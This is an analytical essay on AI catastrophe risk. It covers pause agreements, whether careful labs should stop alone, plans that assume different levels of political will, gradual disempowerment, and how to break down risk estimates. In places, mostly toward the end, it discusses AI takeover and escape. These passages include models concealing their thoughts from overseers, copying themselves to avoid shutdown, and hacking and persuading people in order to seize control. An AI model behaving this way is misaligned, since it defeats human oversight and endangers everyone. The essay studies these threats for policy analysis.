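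This response time shrinks during the pause because the growing compute overhang lets a country that cheats later make the same progress faster. In Gan's example, the follower would need 12 months to reach the leader's level if it started when the pause began, but only 5.74 months if it started two years later. Cooperation stops being worthwhile when the response time falls below 6.89 months, which happens at month 18.9. If both sides also commit to safety research that the other can verify, the agreement can last until month 25.5. Halving the cost of monitoring extends it to month 31.8, while doubling the cost makes cooperation unworkable from the first day.

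Closer rivals have less time. If a follower had as much computing power as the leader but was still six months behind, it would catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

Gan assumes the countries' payoffs and the cost of monitoring, so the exact months mean little. The mechanism is more convincing, and it gives negotiators a specific target. Growing computing power limits how long a pause can last, so a treaty that also limited new chips would allow a longer one. This matters for Plan A, under which the United States and China would reach an agreement in 2029, pause at the level of top human experts in 2035 and restart in 2040. Its five-year pause is nearly twice as long as the longest of Gan's examples. Even where an agreement could work, both countries racing remains a stable outcome, so somebody has to persuade them to stop.

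### The dispute over stopping alone

In autumn 2026, people who agreed that a global pause would be best argued bitterly over what a careful company should do before other developers are persuaded to pause. In *Against SURA*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) sorted the AI Futures Project's plans into two groups. One group, which he called Plan A, includes every plan to bring about a global pause, hopefully one lasting decades, in which people solve alignment, enhance human intelligence or make the pause permanent.

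Alexander's Plan C is for a world in which the race goes on. The leading companies that take alignment seriously would agree to pause together for as long as their joint lead over less careful rivals allows. They would spend that time on alignment and release a superintelligence just before the others catch up. Alexander wants them to wait until the last moment because the most advanced models could then help with the research. He calls the plan dangerous but finds it hard to think of a better one for that world.

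SURA is Alexander's abbreviation for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". As he describes it, its supporters think that careful companies should stop even if others will not, that their worried employees should resign even from alignment jobs, and that a worried country should restrict AI even if its rivals keep racing. He objects that this gives up Plan C for at most a tiny increase in the chance of Plan A. He supports campaigning for a global pause, but wants careful companies to stay ahead in case the campaign fails.

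The economics blogger Nicholas Decker (2026) agrees in *Three Points About AI Safety*. He argues that monitoring and delay cost money, and that a company can afford them only if it has some market power and is ahead of its competitors. If the leaders paused, the companies behind them would catch up, and the industry would take more risks. Gan's figures for two and four companies support part of this, since companies race less when there are fewer of them. An AI company sponsored Decker's post. He also sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within three years, so he has less reason to hurry than most people in the dispute.

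A rough calculation shows what Alexander's argument depends on. Let q be the chance of a global pause if careful companies keep going, and d the amount by which their stopping would raise it. Let A be the chance of survival under a global pause, C the chance if there is no pause and careful companies are in the race, and X the chance if there is no pause and they have dropped out. Stopping alone is the better choice if

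d × (A − X) > (1 − q) × (C − X).

Suppose two people both take q as 10 percent and A as 90 percent. One thinks alignment is so hard that it makes no difference who builds superintelligence, and sets both C and X at 12 percent. The other thinks careful companies would have a 12 percent chance of success and careless ones only 2 percent. Both estimate the overall chance of catastrophe at about 80 percent. The first should favour stopping if it raises the chance of a global pause at all. The second should favour it only if it raises that chance from 10 percent to more than 20 percent.

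For people who are more hopeful about quick AI development, stopping alone is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a global pause by far more. In the discussion under *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a commenter defended Anthropic's refusal to stop alone by assuming that quick development would go well about 80 percent of the time in Anthropic's hands and 60 percent in anyone else's. With those odds and the same q and A, stopping would have to raise the chance of a global pause by 60 percentage points.

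### Stopping with the option to restart

*Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) replies that Alexander attacks a weak version of a unilateral pause. In Irving's version, a leading company announces that it has stopped training more capable models, and perhaps stopped smaller capability experiments too. It moves the staff to alignment and products instead of dismissing them, and invites other companies and governments to join. If others don't follow, the company resumes training.

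This changes the calculation, because a company whose attempt fails loses some of its lead but stays in the race. Suppose the person who gave careful companies a 12 percent chance thinks a failed pause would lower it to 11 percent instead of 2. The pause is then worth trying if it raises the chance of a global pause by a little over 1 percentage point. Irving's reply is strong for anyone who accepts Alexander's reasoning, because they can accept the reply and change very little else.

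Irving also disputes that a company would find it easier to promise "we will stop if the others do" than to stop alone. To keep that promise, it would have to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals, which companies seldom do. A company that stops alone can define the pause to suit its own teams and begin at once. But under his plan the company must still judge whether its rivals have responded before it decides to restart, and managers who want to resume will find it easy to conclude that the rivals haven't.

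Anthropic has provided a small example of how much lead a developer might lose in a trial pause. It delayed the pretraining of its next model, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. Amodei called this very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But the delay may do little to reduce the danger. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Eli Lifland (2026) reports that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days in the AI Futures Project's model, because the company's other research continues. That figure is probably slightly too low. Even so, a pause like Irving's would have to cover more than pretraining to delay dangerous capabilities by much, and the developer would then lose more of its lead.

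The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, accepts what he considers Alexander's best point, that a global pause may well fail and that much of humanity's chance of survival lies in worlds where it does. He doubts that stopping hurts in those worlds, because advances by a careful company leave everyone with less time, and employees who resign with a public warning can alert governments. Plan C might suffer if every careful person withdrew completely. Mowshowitz expects reasonable steps in that direction to help both plans, but he is unsure whether the effect would be positive or negative. He thinks C − X is small and might be negative for the decisions people actually face.

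This correction is useful because one researcher's resignation does not give another company the lead. But it also does little to bring about a treaty, so the comparison remains close and depends on the person. A well-known scientist's warning could be worth more than their work, while the reverse might be true for a competent engineer who is unknown outside the company.

### Can the careful side race?

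Vitalik Buterin (2026), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects to Plan C on moral grounds in *Contra Scott on SURA*. He summarises its first stage as careful companies racing to widen their lead. He considers this functionally the same as the openly nationalistic argument for acceleration, in which "we" are the good side and must therefore build the dangerous thing before the bad side does. He prefers principles that would make the world better if everyone followed them. A rule that the good side should race fails this test because nearly every side considers itself good.

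In Ben Pace's *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (2026), Alexander says his first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause among the most careful companies. If both fail, he does not think the better side should surrender. He would not ask Ukraine to stop fighting on the grounds that war is evil, or ask one country to give up its nuclear weapons while its enemies keep theirs.

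Pace answers with analogies in which the defensive weapon is itself the danger. In one, a country stockpiles enough nuclear weapons to cause human extinction in order to stop another country from doing so first. He asks whether a government that had foiled the first plot should reward the people behind the second.

The two sets of analogies differ over alignment more than over races. Ukraine's army does not threaten to destroy Ukraine, and a nuclear deterrent can protect a country without being fired, but Plan C ends with the careful companies releasing a superintelligence. Alexander's comparison with self-defence is reasonable if they have a good chance of controlling it. Pace's comparison is closer if that chance is very poor, because they would probably cause the catastrophe they set out to prevent.

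Buterin's objection raises a separate question of whether a careful company's speed makes others go faster. Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard* gives no general answer. When one company slows slightly, its rivals slow too if the prize is large enough compared with the rest of their business, and otherwise speed up. With Gan's main figures, a slight slowdown leaves rivals' speed unchanged, but a larger one makes them slow too. Gan also assumes that all the companies are equally safe, so his model leaves out Alexander's main reason for wanting some of them to stay ahead.

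### How much a lead can buy

Plan C also depends on how much alignment research fits into a lead. Alexander gives leads of six months and two months as examples. In the little-time case, where researchers have a 20 percent chance of success in a year, six extra months lower the risk from 80 percent to 72, and two lower it to 77. If help from the most advanced models made research five times as productive during the six months, the risk would fall to 46 percent. Alexander's preference for spending the lead late makes sense if the models can provide that help and researchers can check it.

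Lifland expects a lead of this size to be far too short. He thinks making the risk very small requires many years of slowdown, even with AI speeding up safety research. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so international coordination is probably necessary. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an agreement. The agreement could be Plan A, or Plan S, which would delay superintelligence until people can build it safely.

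Lifland would resume development only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as possible without losing, while trying to slow China down. That fallback is the AI Futures Project's Plan B, which Alexander includes in his Plan C. Lifland's sequence is therefore a national version of Irving's, in which a country starts pausing alone and resumes if no other country joins.

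Many critics think the negotiations would be hopeless. The common objections Mowshowitz collects in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* include that America would never accept such a deal and that China never would. Those are political claims, and someone could believe them whether they were optimistic or pessimistic about alignment. Lifland and Alexander disagree less about politics than about the technical question of what a few months of research can achieve. Progress on alignment could narrow their disagreement even if the race continued unchanged.

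### Agreements between competitors

Plan C has a legal difficulty that Plan A avoids. Under Plan C, leading companies would agree among themselves to slow down, and American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they produce. A safety motive may not be a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of professional engineers that had barred its members from competitive bidding, and rejected the argument that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. A court might be more willing to allow a joint limit on training dangerous models, but a company's lawyers cannot promise that it would.

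Joint work on alignment methods is easier to defend, since it need not restrict anyone's output. Progress that made safety easier to achieve also helped most in the two-team race. Another advantage of Irving's plan is that a company can pause by itself without an agreement, though publicly offering to stay paused only if named rivals join could attract regulators' attention.

Competition law also rests on the idea that more competitors are usually better for the public. In Gan's scenario, going from two racing companies to four raises the probability of catastrophe from 53 percent to 81 percent. If each additional company also adds its own danger, companies may race less hard, but the total risk still rises with every company from one to five. A government worried about catastrophe would therefore have to weigh the usual benefits of breaking up a dominant AI company against a faster race.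 It could also remove the obstacle to a joint slowdown by imposing the limit itself, because companies that obey the same law need no agreement with one another.

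## What follows if the danger comes from weak institutions?

A government can end a race between companies by limiting all of them, provided it chooses the right limit and enforces it. Someone who doubts that governments can do this may expect a catastrophe even without a race, because a developer with no rivals can still be careless, officials can misread the evidence, and people can use a perfectly obedient AI to do terrible things.

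### Failure without a rival

Suppose one company is so far ahead that nobody can catch it. It knows how to align a superintelligence but needs six months to check the result. Gan's model of the race uses a discount rate of 0.25 percent a month, so the delay would cost the company about 1.5 percent of its value. If the managers count only the company's own losses, they will skip the check if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by less than about 1.5 percentage points. A 1.5 percent chance of killing all eight billion people amounts to 120 million expected deaths.

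Strict liability might make the company take those deaths into account, but it would not help if the managers were wrong about the risk. If they feel sure the check will find nothing, they may skip it however much they care about other people.

Evan Hubinger of Anthropic has written that if developers only had to train away easily detected bad behaviour, he would not expect them to fail. But they would still have to do the work, and a method that aligned one model may need adjusting for the next. A developer in a hurry may discover this only after the new model has escaped its control, and a chief executive who wants power or profit sooner may not wait for the adjustment. So a person can think alignment is easy and still give a high catastrophe estimate, because they don't trust the people who would have to do it.

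Making an AI pursue its developers' intentions also does not ensure that those intentions are good. Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), lists misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks, but its technical proposals cover only the first two. Structural risks come from the way many people, companies and states interact, so no single developer can remove them by improving its own model.

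A small extension of the earlier model separates the two problems. Let a be the chance that superintelligence is aligned when somebody releases it, and g the chance that people and institutions then keep humanity in control of its future. The risk is

1 − a × g.

If a is 0.5 and g is 0.4, the risk is 80 percent. Perfect alignment would lower it only to 60 percent, while perfect institutions would lower it to 50 percent even if they did nothing for alignment. Perfect institutions would probably also raise a by making developers finish their checks. If a is already 1 and g is 0.2, the risk is again 80 percent, and alignment research can't reduce it at all.

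### Losing influence gradually

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a catastrophe that requires neither a misaligned AI nor anyone who intends harm. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need human work to run. If AI did that work better and more cheaply, people would lose the influence that comes from being needed.

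In the United States, about 60 percent of national income has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the economy, so companies compete to sell workers what they want. If AI took over most jobs, wages would shrink, and companies would have less reason to produce for households. States also need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Governments that rely on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them. A government that relied on taxes from AI companies would be in a similar position, and it could use automated police to suppress a protest without needing human officers, who might refuse.

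Nobody has to plan any of this. Managers who insist that people make decisions may lose business to managers who don't, and each AI may do what its owner asks. People might even grow richer for a while as their share of economic power fell, but later be unable to afford land, energy or other necessities that AI-run businesses could use more profitably. Kulveit and colleagues therefore think aligning individual systems is not enough. They quote the researcher Andrew Critch, who in 2024 estimated an additional 50 percent chance that humanity would gradually cede control to AI and die out as a result. Aligning each system with its owner's wishes would do little to lower that part of his estimate.

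The obvious remedies can move the problem elsewhere. If the state taxes AI companies to pay everyone an income, people depend on a state that no longer depends on them. This happens even in *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's recommended scenario, where, according to Hamamoto's *What Is AI 2040* (2026), a dividend for American adults reaches about $1 million by 2035 and the employment rate falls to 17 percent by 2038. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, the state could easily ignore those citizens even though they would be rich.

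This argument shows that people could gradually lose influence, but not how likely they are to let that happen. In many countries pensioners live largely on state payments and still have a great deal of political power, because they vote. Voting might protect people less if AI replaced the officials, judges and soldiers who uphold election results. *Why do we need social singularity* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, says they share the assumption that AI progress continues uninterrupted while humans lose influence. That assumption may be wrong, because mass unemployment could provoke voters to restrict AI, or leave AI companies short of paying customers, while people still had the power to respond.

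A halt would only partly address gradual disempowerment. It would stop companies from building more capable replacements for people, but they could keep replacing people with existing models. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring how many important decisions AI makes, requiring human oversight of critical ones, and taxing AI revenue to support human participation. They expect limits on AI's influence to be mostly stopgaps, because the more money a limit costs, the more reason companies have to evade it. A country that adopts such limits alone may also fall behind economies that leave people with less control.

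### How much depends on political will

*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) separates how difficult alignment is from how much effort people make to deal with it. Its five plans each assume less political will than the one before.

| Plan | Who is willing to act | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| A | countries, in strong cooperation | spend about ten years on extensive safety work and a slow, controlled takeoff |
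| B | the US government | secure one to three years of lead time for safety work |
| C | the leading AI company | spend a lead of two to nine months on misalignment, then hand work over to AI quickly |
| D | a small team inside a company | use limited computing power to get safety research out of AI systems and prepare a plausibly safe handover |
| E | almost nobody | no dedicated safety effort, so the priority is to create political will |

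Greenblatt puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7 percent under Plan A and 75 percent under Plan E. His view of the technical problem is the same in both estimates, which differ more than tenfold because they assume different levels of effort. Much of the difference comes from time, since Plan A provides a decade and Plan C only months. In his framework, political will matters largely because it provides that time.

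Eli Lifland later made a similar comparison for *AI 2040*, which Greenblatt co-wrote, and Hamamoto reports the results. This comparison uses the same letters but changes some of the plans. Plan B is now to sabotage China's AI projects to widen America's lead, and Plan D is a race in which companies spend at least 1 percent of their resources on safety. Takeoff here means the period from AI that automates coding to AI capable of taking over.

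| Plan in *AI 2040* | Length of takeoff | Risk of misaligned takeover | Chance of a great future | Authors' odds that it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, verified slowdown | 6 years | 28% | 42% | 3–15% |
| B, sabotage | 2–3 years | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| C+, domestic regulation | 1.5 years | 55% | 25% | 8–25% |
| C, leading company spends its lead | 1.1 years | 60% | 20% | 10–20% |
| D, race | 1 year | 75% | 10% | 25–50% |

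Lifland has little confidence in the exact figures, though he is confident that Plan A is substantially better than Plans B to D. If the figures are roughly right, effort on safety matters as well as time. Takeoff lasts only about a month longer under Plan C than under Plan D, yet the risk is 15 points lower, probably because the leading company puts much more effort into safety. The figures also imply that much can go wrong after alignment succeeds. Under Plan A, humanity has a 72 percent chance of avoiding a misaligned takeover but only a 42 percent chance of a great future. The outcomes that make up the 30-point difference need not all be catastrophes, but better alignment alone would not make them great futures.

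Despite the low risk under Plan A, Greenblatt directs most effort to his Plans C and D because he considers how likely each situation is and thinks the staff and leaders of AI companies could make a critical difference in the likelier ones. On Lifland's figures, for example, shifting one percentage point of probability from Plan D to Plan A lowers the overall risk by 0.47 points. If Plan D has a 50 percent chance of happening, safety staff could lower the overall risk slightly more by reducing the risk within Plan D from 75 percent to 74. If it has a 25 percent chance, they would have to reduce the risk within it by about two points. A good engineer at a leading company may well find that easier than making an international agreement one percentage point more likely, while a senior diplomat may not.

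In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Mowshowitz quotes Greenblatt as calling Plan A unlikely but worth pushing for, because even a partial or poorly executed version would help. This matters to anyone who expects governments to perform badly, since they would have little use for a plan that works only when officials do everything right.

### When the remedy needs the same institutions

Institutions weak enough to make a catastrophe likely can also mishandle the attempt to prevent it. A forum post from June 2026, *Concerning macrostrategic implications of Fable 5 export*, describes a possible example, a US export restriction on Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5. The post argues that the government slowed the most safety-focused laboratory for reasons unrelated to existential risk. It also warns that companies might hold back because they could not tell which models the government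 would suddenly restrict. If that account is right, the government was able to slow AI development but chose its target badly.

In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) takes this problem seriously and still argues for restraint. He works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity. Safety research takes time, so people need some way to slow down if each new generation of AI arrives before researchers know how to make it safe. In his view, anyone who accepts that this could happen but rejects restraint is in effect planning to die if it does. He therefore wants governments and companies to "build the brakes" so that they can stop if the evidence shows they must.

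Carlsmith sees the best chance of doing this within one country, though he is fairly pessimistic even there. A neutral regulator could examine each company's case that its next system is safe, and the law could forbid the company to proceed without approval. The regulator wouldn't need to control an AI of its own, just as the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft without building any. Companies could also keep their methods secret from one another.

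This is much harder between rival countries. An American developer would have to show its methods to an international body, and its government would expect some of the inspectors to pass those methods to China. Countries might avoid that problem by merging their projects or by letting one dominant power enforce the rules, but either would concentrate control over AI, which is the outcome that worries Carlsmith most. He also fears that democracies could lose their lead to authoritarian states, which might then use AI to gain lasting military and economic dominance. Badly designed restraint could also cause a political backlash without making anyone safer.

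Plan A tries to avoid a single controlling authority. Rodriguez and Cox report that each country would regulate its own companies while other countries verified that it did. Nearly all AI research would also become public, which would let dozens of companies in many countries catch up. That would spread power more widely but also give authoritarian governments the methods that Carlsmith worries they could obtain.

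In *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe*, the blogger thedavidsj thinks that whoever controlled the world's computing power could create a permanent authoritarian society, and that a period of rapid democratic backsliding is an especially bad time to set up such control. This is a serious objection to a strict halt, but how much it should count depends on the risk without a halt.

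Suppose a working halt would halve the risk of an AI catastrophe, and governments have an even chance of making it work. Suppose also that the attempt might create a permanent tyranny, which someone considers as bad as extinction. If the risk starts at 80 percent, attempting the halt raises the average chance of survival from 20 percent to 40, so the attempt does more harm than good only if the chance of tyranny, if humanity survives, exceeds 50 percent. If the risk starts at 20 percent, the attempt raises survival only from 80 percent to 85, and a 6 percent chance of tyranny is enough to cancel the benefit. People who distrust governments equally can therefore disagree about a strict halt because they disagree about the danger of AI.

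Institutions might also improve with more time. Axios' *First look* (2026) includes governments' lack of time to deal with policy among the problems that *AI 2040* aims to reduce by slowing down. Political will can also change quickly. Carlsmith mentions the Second World War, in which the Allies mobilised 60 to 80 million people. But an emergency that prompts such effort can also weaken the limits on those in charge, so it can make a halt possible while making its abuse more likely.

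### Stopping or approving

Carlsmith distinguishes red-lighting (stopping further progress) from green-lighting (approving systems that are safe enough to build). Red-lighting looks easier for a weak institution. An inspector can see a large data centre and check whether it is training a new model, but needs much more expertise to judge whether that model is deceiving its developers. A simple ban also gives a corrupt or inexperienced official fewer decisions to get wrong, and it doesn't require rival countries to share their methods.

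In the first year of the international deal in *AI 2040*, countries declare their large purchases of computing equipment, inspect one another's data centres and pause all new training. By the end of that year, the United States and China are each confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1 percent of AI computing power. Research restarts only after that, under rules that require regulators to judge its safety.

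Nate Soares doubts that people would make that judgement well. He calls Plan A the best concrete vision of a positive future he has seen, but expects people who work on alignment with AI to converge on wrong answers. He thinks an honest investigation would probably conclude that nobody should build superintelligence with anything like current methods, but he doubts people would listen. He can imagine an especially competent and lucky humanity heeding the warning signs and switching to a full shutdown. If he is right about how people behave, regulators should approve as little as possible.

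Some mistakes are also easier to undo than others. A regulator who wrongly stops a safe project can later let it resume, although people may lose benefits or even their lives during the delay, but one who wrongly approves a dangerous superintelligence may never get another chance. Institutions that make many mistakes should therefore lean towards stopping, unless the system that enforces the stop is itself hard to undo.

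The best reply is that a halt only postpones the difficult judgements, and becomes harder to enforce the longer it lasts. Carlsmith cites an estimate that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with 1 percent of the leader's computing power could catch up with a leader who stood still in about four and a half years. The inspectors in *AI 2040* could therefore do their job well in the first year and still miss enough equipment to matter later.

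Over ten years, the same rate would produce 15 halvings. A model that needs 100,000 chips to train today would then need about three, so inspectors would have to look for something the size of a desktop computer. Progress would probably slow during a halt, since researchers would have less computing power for experiments. But a ban lasting decades might still require governments to monitor individual researchers, which would greatly increase the danger of tyranny.

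A halt also requires officials to decide which safety research may continue, whether a new use of an existing model is harmless, and eventually whether development can resume. Carlsmith thinks controls on computing power could hold for at least a few years, and that these would be the most valuable years for alignment research. He doubts a halt could last for decades, so he wants any system of restraint to include a way to approve further development. *AI 2040* also rejects an indefinite shutdown, predicting that the agreement would become unstable.

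A temporary halt therefore suits weak institutions better than a permanent one. Officials can mostly follow simple rules about visible equipment in the first years, but they will need more skill later. Governments that choose a halt should use those first years to train independent evaluators and agree on what evidence would justify restarting.

### Building the ability to stop

Governments can start building that skill before they agree on a halt. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) recommends avoiding overregulation in the short term while strengthening governments' capacity to act. It rejects the assumption that making AI safer always means slowing it down. Someone who doubts officials' judgement has good reason to like this approach, since knowledgeable officials are less likely to restrict the wrong company or miss a real danger. But the approach works only if officials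 gain that knowledge before they need it and are then willing to use their powers.

Technical research also remains useful. Carlsmith rejects the view that people worried about AI should abandon alignment research and campaign only for restraint. A careless developer may ignore a new safety method, but a regulator can require it. Methods that outsiders can check are especially valuable because nobody has to take the developer's word. Research that shows how a model misbehaves can also persuade officials to act in time.

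To prevent abuse, Carlsmith suggests publishing what regulators do, giving their powers an expiry date and dividing oversight between independent bodies. Dividing oversight can also make up for some incompetence. Suppose each of two bodies can stop a project, and each misses a real danger 40 percent of the time. If their mistakes are independent, both miss it only 16 percent of the time. False alarms become more common, since if each body wrongly stops a safe project 10 percent of the time, at least one will do so 19 percent of the time. The extra false alarms are acceptable when a mistaken approval could kill everyone. But the two bodies must be able to gather their own evidence, because if both rely on the developer's tests, they will tend to miss the same dangers.

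## How can one tell which source drives an estimate?

Most people who give a high estimate have several worries at once, and there is usually no single correct way to divide an 80 percent estimate among those worries.

### Why blame cannot simply be divided

Suppose humanity survives only if researchers solve alignment, which has a 40 percent chance, and developers are willing to adopt the solution, which has a 50 percent chance. If the two are independent, the chance of survival is 0.4 × 0.5, or 20 percent, and the risk is 80 percent.

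| | Developers willing to adopt | Developers unwilling |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment solved | survival, 20% | catastrophe, 20% |
| Alignment not solved | catastrophe, 30% | catastrophe, 30% |

Guaranteeing a solution would lower the risk by 30 points, because it would help only where developers are willing to use it. Guaranteeing adoption would lower the risk by 20 points. Guaranteeing both would remove all 80 points, 30 more than the sum of the two separate effects. The extra 30 come from the bottom-right cell, where researchers fail and developers would have ignored a solution anyway. Fixing only one problem would not lower the risk there, so those points can't be attributed to either problem alone.

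One can still force a division of the 80 points by averaging over the two possible orders. If the solution comes first, it gets credit for 30 points and adoption for the other 50. If adoption comes first, it gets 20 and the solution gets 60. The averages are 45 points for the solution and 35 for adoption. Lloyd Shapley proposed this kind of average in 1953 to divide a group's gains from cooperation among its members.

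This division is a reasonable way to apportion the risk but a poor guide to spending, because nobody can buy a guaranteed solution or guaranteed adoption. Suppose a research grant would raise the chance of a solution from 40 percent to 50, while the same money spent campaigning for a law would raise the chance of adoption from 50 percent to 65. The grant would lower the risk by 5 points and the campaign by 6, so the campaign is the better choice even though the division attributes more of the risk to the missing solution. If adoption were already certain, the same grant would lower the risk by 10 points. Deciding what to fund requires these marginal effects, which can't be read from the figures of 45 and 35.

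It is therefore more useful to ask people how their estimate would change if only one thing changed. Someone who says that a guaranteed solution would lower the risk to 50 percent implies a 50 percent chance that the solution would be adopted. Greenblatt and Lifland come close to this by giving a separate estimate for each plan, although their plans change time and effort together.

### Estimates built in steps

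Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) multiplies the probabilities of six steps to estimate the chance of catastrophe by 2070. Each probability is conditional on the earlier steps having happened.

| Step | Probability | What it mostly concerns |
|---|---|---|
| People can affordably build highly capable AI that plans and understands its situation | 65% | timeline |
| They have strong incentives to build and use it | 80% | competition |
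| Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive ones that do | 40% | technical difficulty |
| Some systems in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | difficulty and adoption |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | AI capability and human response |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | values |

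The product is about 5 percent. The chain can't be used to single out one step as the source, because halving the probability of any of the six halves the result, and making any of them impossible removes the risk. It is more useful for finding where two people disagree. If one person raises the third step to 80 percent and the other raises the fifth to 80 percent, both get a total of about 10 percent. But the first has more reason to fund alignment research, and the second has more reason to look for ways to stop an AI that is already misbehaving.

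Carlsmith later raised his estimate to over 10 percent. The forum question *How should we think about the decision relevance of models estimating p(doom)?* asks whether this changed any of his recommendations, and its writer could not tell. Even if Carlsmith had become certain of the chain's first two steps, the product would have risen only to 9.9 percent. So if he still accepted the chain, he must have become more pessimistic about at least one later step. Shorter timelines could explain that only indirectly, for example by leaving researchers less time to make systems safe.

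A chain can also make catastrophe look less likely than it is, because every extra step lowers the product. Nate Soares objected to this kind of reasoning, arguing that survival, rather than catastrophe, requires many things to go right. Six conditions for survival, each with an 80 percent chance, would leave a 74 percent risk. The two approaches must agree if every probability is right. But people seldom give any single step a probability close to certainty, so whichever outcome is broken into steps tends to look unlikely.

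In 2022 a forum writer called Froolow added uncertainty about the probability of each step to Carlsmith's model and argued that low-risk worlds are more likely than people intuitively expect. For example, if catastrophe needs four steps, and each step's probability is equally likely to be 90 percent or 10 percent, the average risk is 0.5⁴, or about 6 percent, but the median is only 0.8 percent. About two thirds of the average comes from the one case in sixteen where all four steps are likely.

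A person deciding whether to take the risk should use the average, so the low median should not reassure them. The average assumes that the uncertainties are independent. If the four steps are always likely or unlikely together, the average rises to 33 percent. Something like this could easily be true, since an AI that is hard to align may also be hard to stop.

Froolow's advice to funders is more convincing. As *How should we think about the decision relevance of models estimating p(doom)?* summarises it, funders should prepare for both a high-risk and a low-risk world instead of a medium-risk one, and spend much more on finding out which they are in. They should also study narrower questions than the overall risk, such as whether humanity could stop an AI with substantial resources from taking over. Answering such questions would reveal more about the source of the danger than a more precise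 estimate of the overall risk.

### What surveys and debates reveal

In May 2021, Rob Bensinger of MIRI tried to separate two causes by sending two questions to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk. He asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because humanity had not done enough technical safety research. He also asked how likely the same outcome was because AI systems had not done what the people deploying them intended. The 44 people who replied gave median answers of 20 percent to the first question and 30 percent to the second.

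The two answers together are more informative than either alone. Someone who thinks researchers need more time should give high answers to both questions. Someone who thinks alignment is impossible should give a low answer on research, because no amount would be enough, and a high one on AI systems. But someone who expects developers to ignore a known solution might also give a low answer on research and a high one on AI systems, so the answers don't distinguish these two views. The gap between the medians also doesn't measure the share of risk that research cannot remove, because the median respondent on one question may not be the median respondent on the other. The survey also predates ChatGPT and covered a small group of people who had chosen to work on the problem.

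In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, mostly forecasters with excellent records, to debate for eight weeks and find out why they disagreed. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) reports the results. The median estimate of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 ended at 20 percent among the worried and 0.12 percent among the sceptics, hardly closer than at the start. Yet both groups thought powerful AI was about 90 percent likely by 2100, so they largely agreed that it would arrive this century. The participants also looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030. The most useful was whether independent evaluators would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down, but the answer would on average close only about 5 percent of the gap between the groups' estimates.

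The two groups' estimates were much closer for the next thousand years, with the sceptics giving a median of 30 percent for some very serious harm from AI and the worried group 40 percent. The sceptics mostly expected change to be slower and wanted stronger evidence before believing in an unprecedented event. These differences explain why one person gives 20 percent and another almost nothing, but they help us much less to tell whether two worried people are worried for the same reason.

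Severin Field's 2025 survey of 111 AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found two broad outlooks, with some experts seeing AI as a controllable tool and others as an uncontrollable agent. Although 78 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, only 21 percent had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek things like resources and self-preservation. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such ideas. Learning about the arguments may make people worry, or people who already worry may read more about them. In either case, a low estimate may sometimes come from not having considered a danger, and a survey that collects only numbers would not reveal this.

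More recent debates reveal more about individuals' reasons, though they involve very few people. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Daniel Kokotajlo and the researcher Ege Erdil disagreed less than he had expected. Kokotajlo gave more than a 50 percent chance, and Erdil about 20 percent, that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. They also disagreed about how well future AIs would treat people and how much it matters that current ones mostly seem nice. Events will settle the disagreement about timing in about two years, but the one about how AIs would treat people could last until AI is already powerful enough for the answer to matter.

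Geoffrey Irving and Eliezer Yudkowsky began a debate in August 2026 by taking turns stating beliefs, while the other showed how much he disagreed by the height of his hand. According to *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026), Yudkowsky said that aligning superintelligence was beyond current human institutions and anything close to them, and Irving signalled strong disagreement. Both men want AI development to stop, so their policy preference alone would not have revealed this disagreement.

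### When the estimate expresses ignorance

Unlike the other estimates considered so far, the 50 percent estimate in Irving's TIME essay reflects unresolved questions rather than one mechanism that would probably kill everyone. But ignorance alone does not justify even odds. Nobody gives a new kind of battery a 50 percent chance of causing human extinction just because they haven't studied it. Irving needs reasons to think the danger is serious, as well as reasons to doubt that anyone understands it.

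*Media Monitor* (2026), a news summary of the essay, lists four skills that Irving thinks would be enough for an AI to kill all humans. An AI could hack into computers to take them over and move between them, and it could persuade people to act for it. It would also need to conceal its thoughts, which Irving says the latest models do increasingly often, and to plan and coordinate with other agents. He thinks these skills are very close to the ones companies deliberately train for. That supports the claim that developers will build AI capable of killing everyone, but leaves open whether such an AI would want to.

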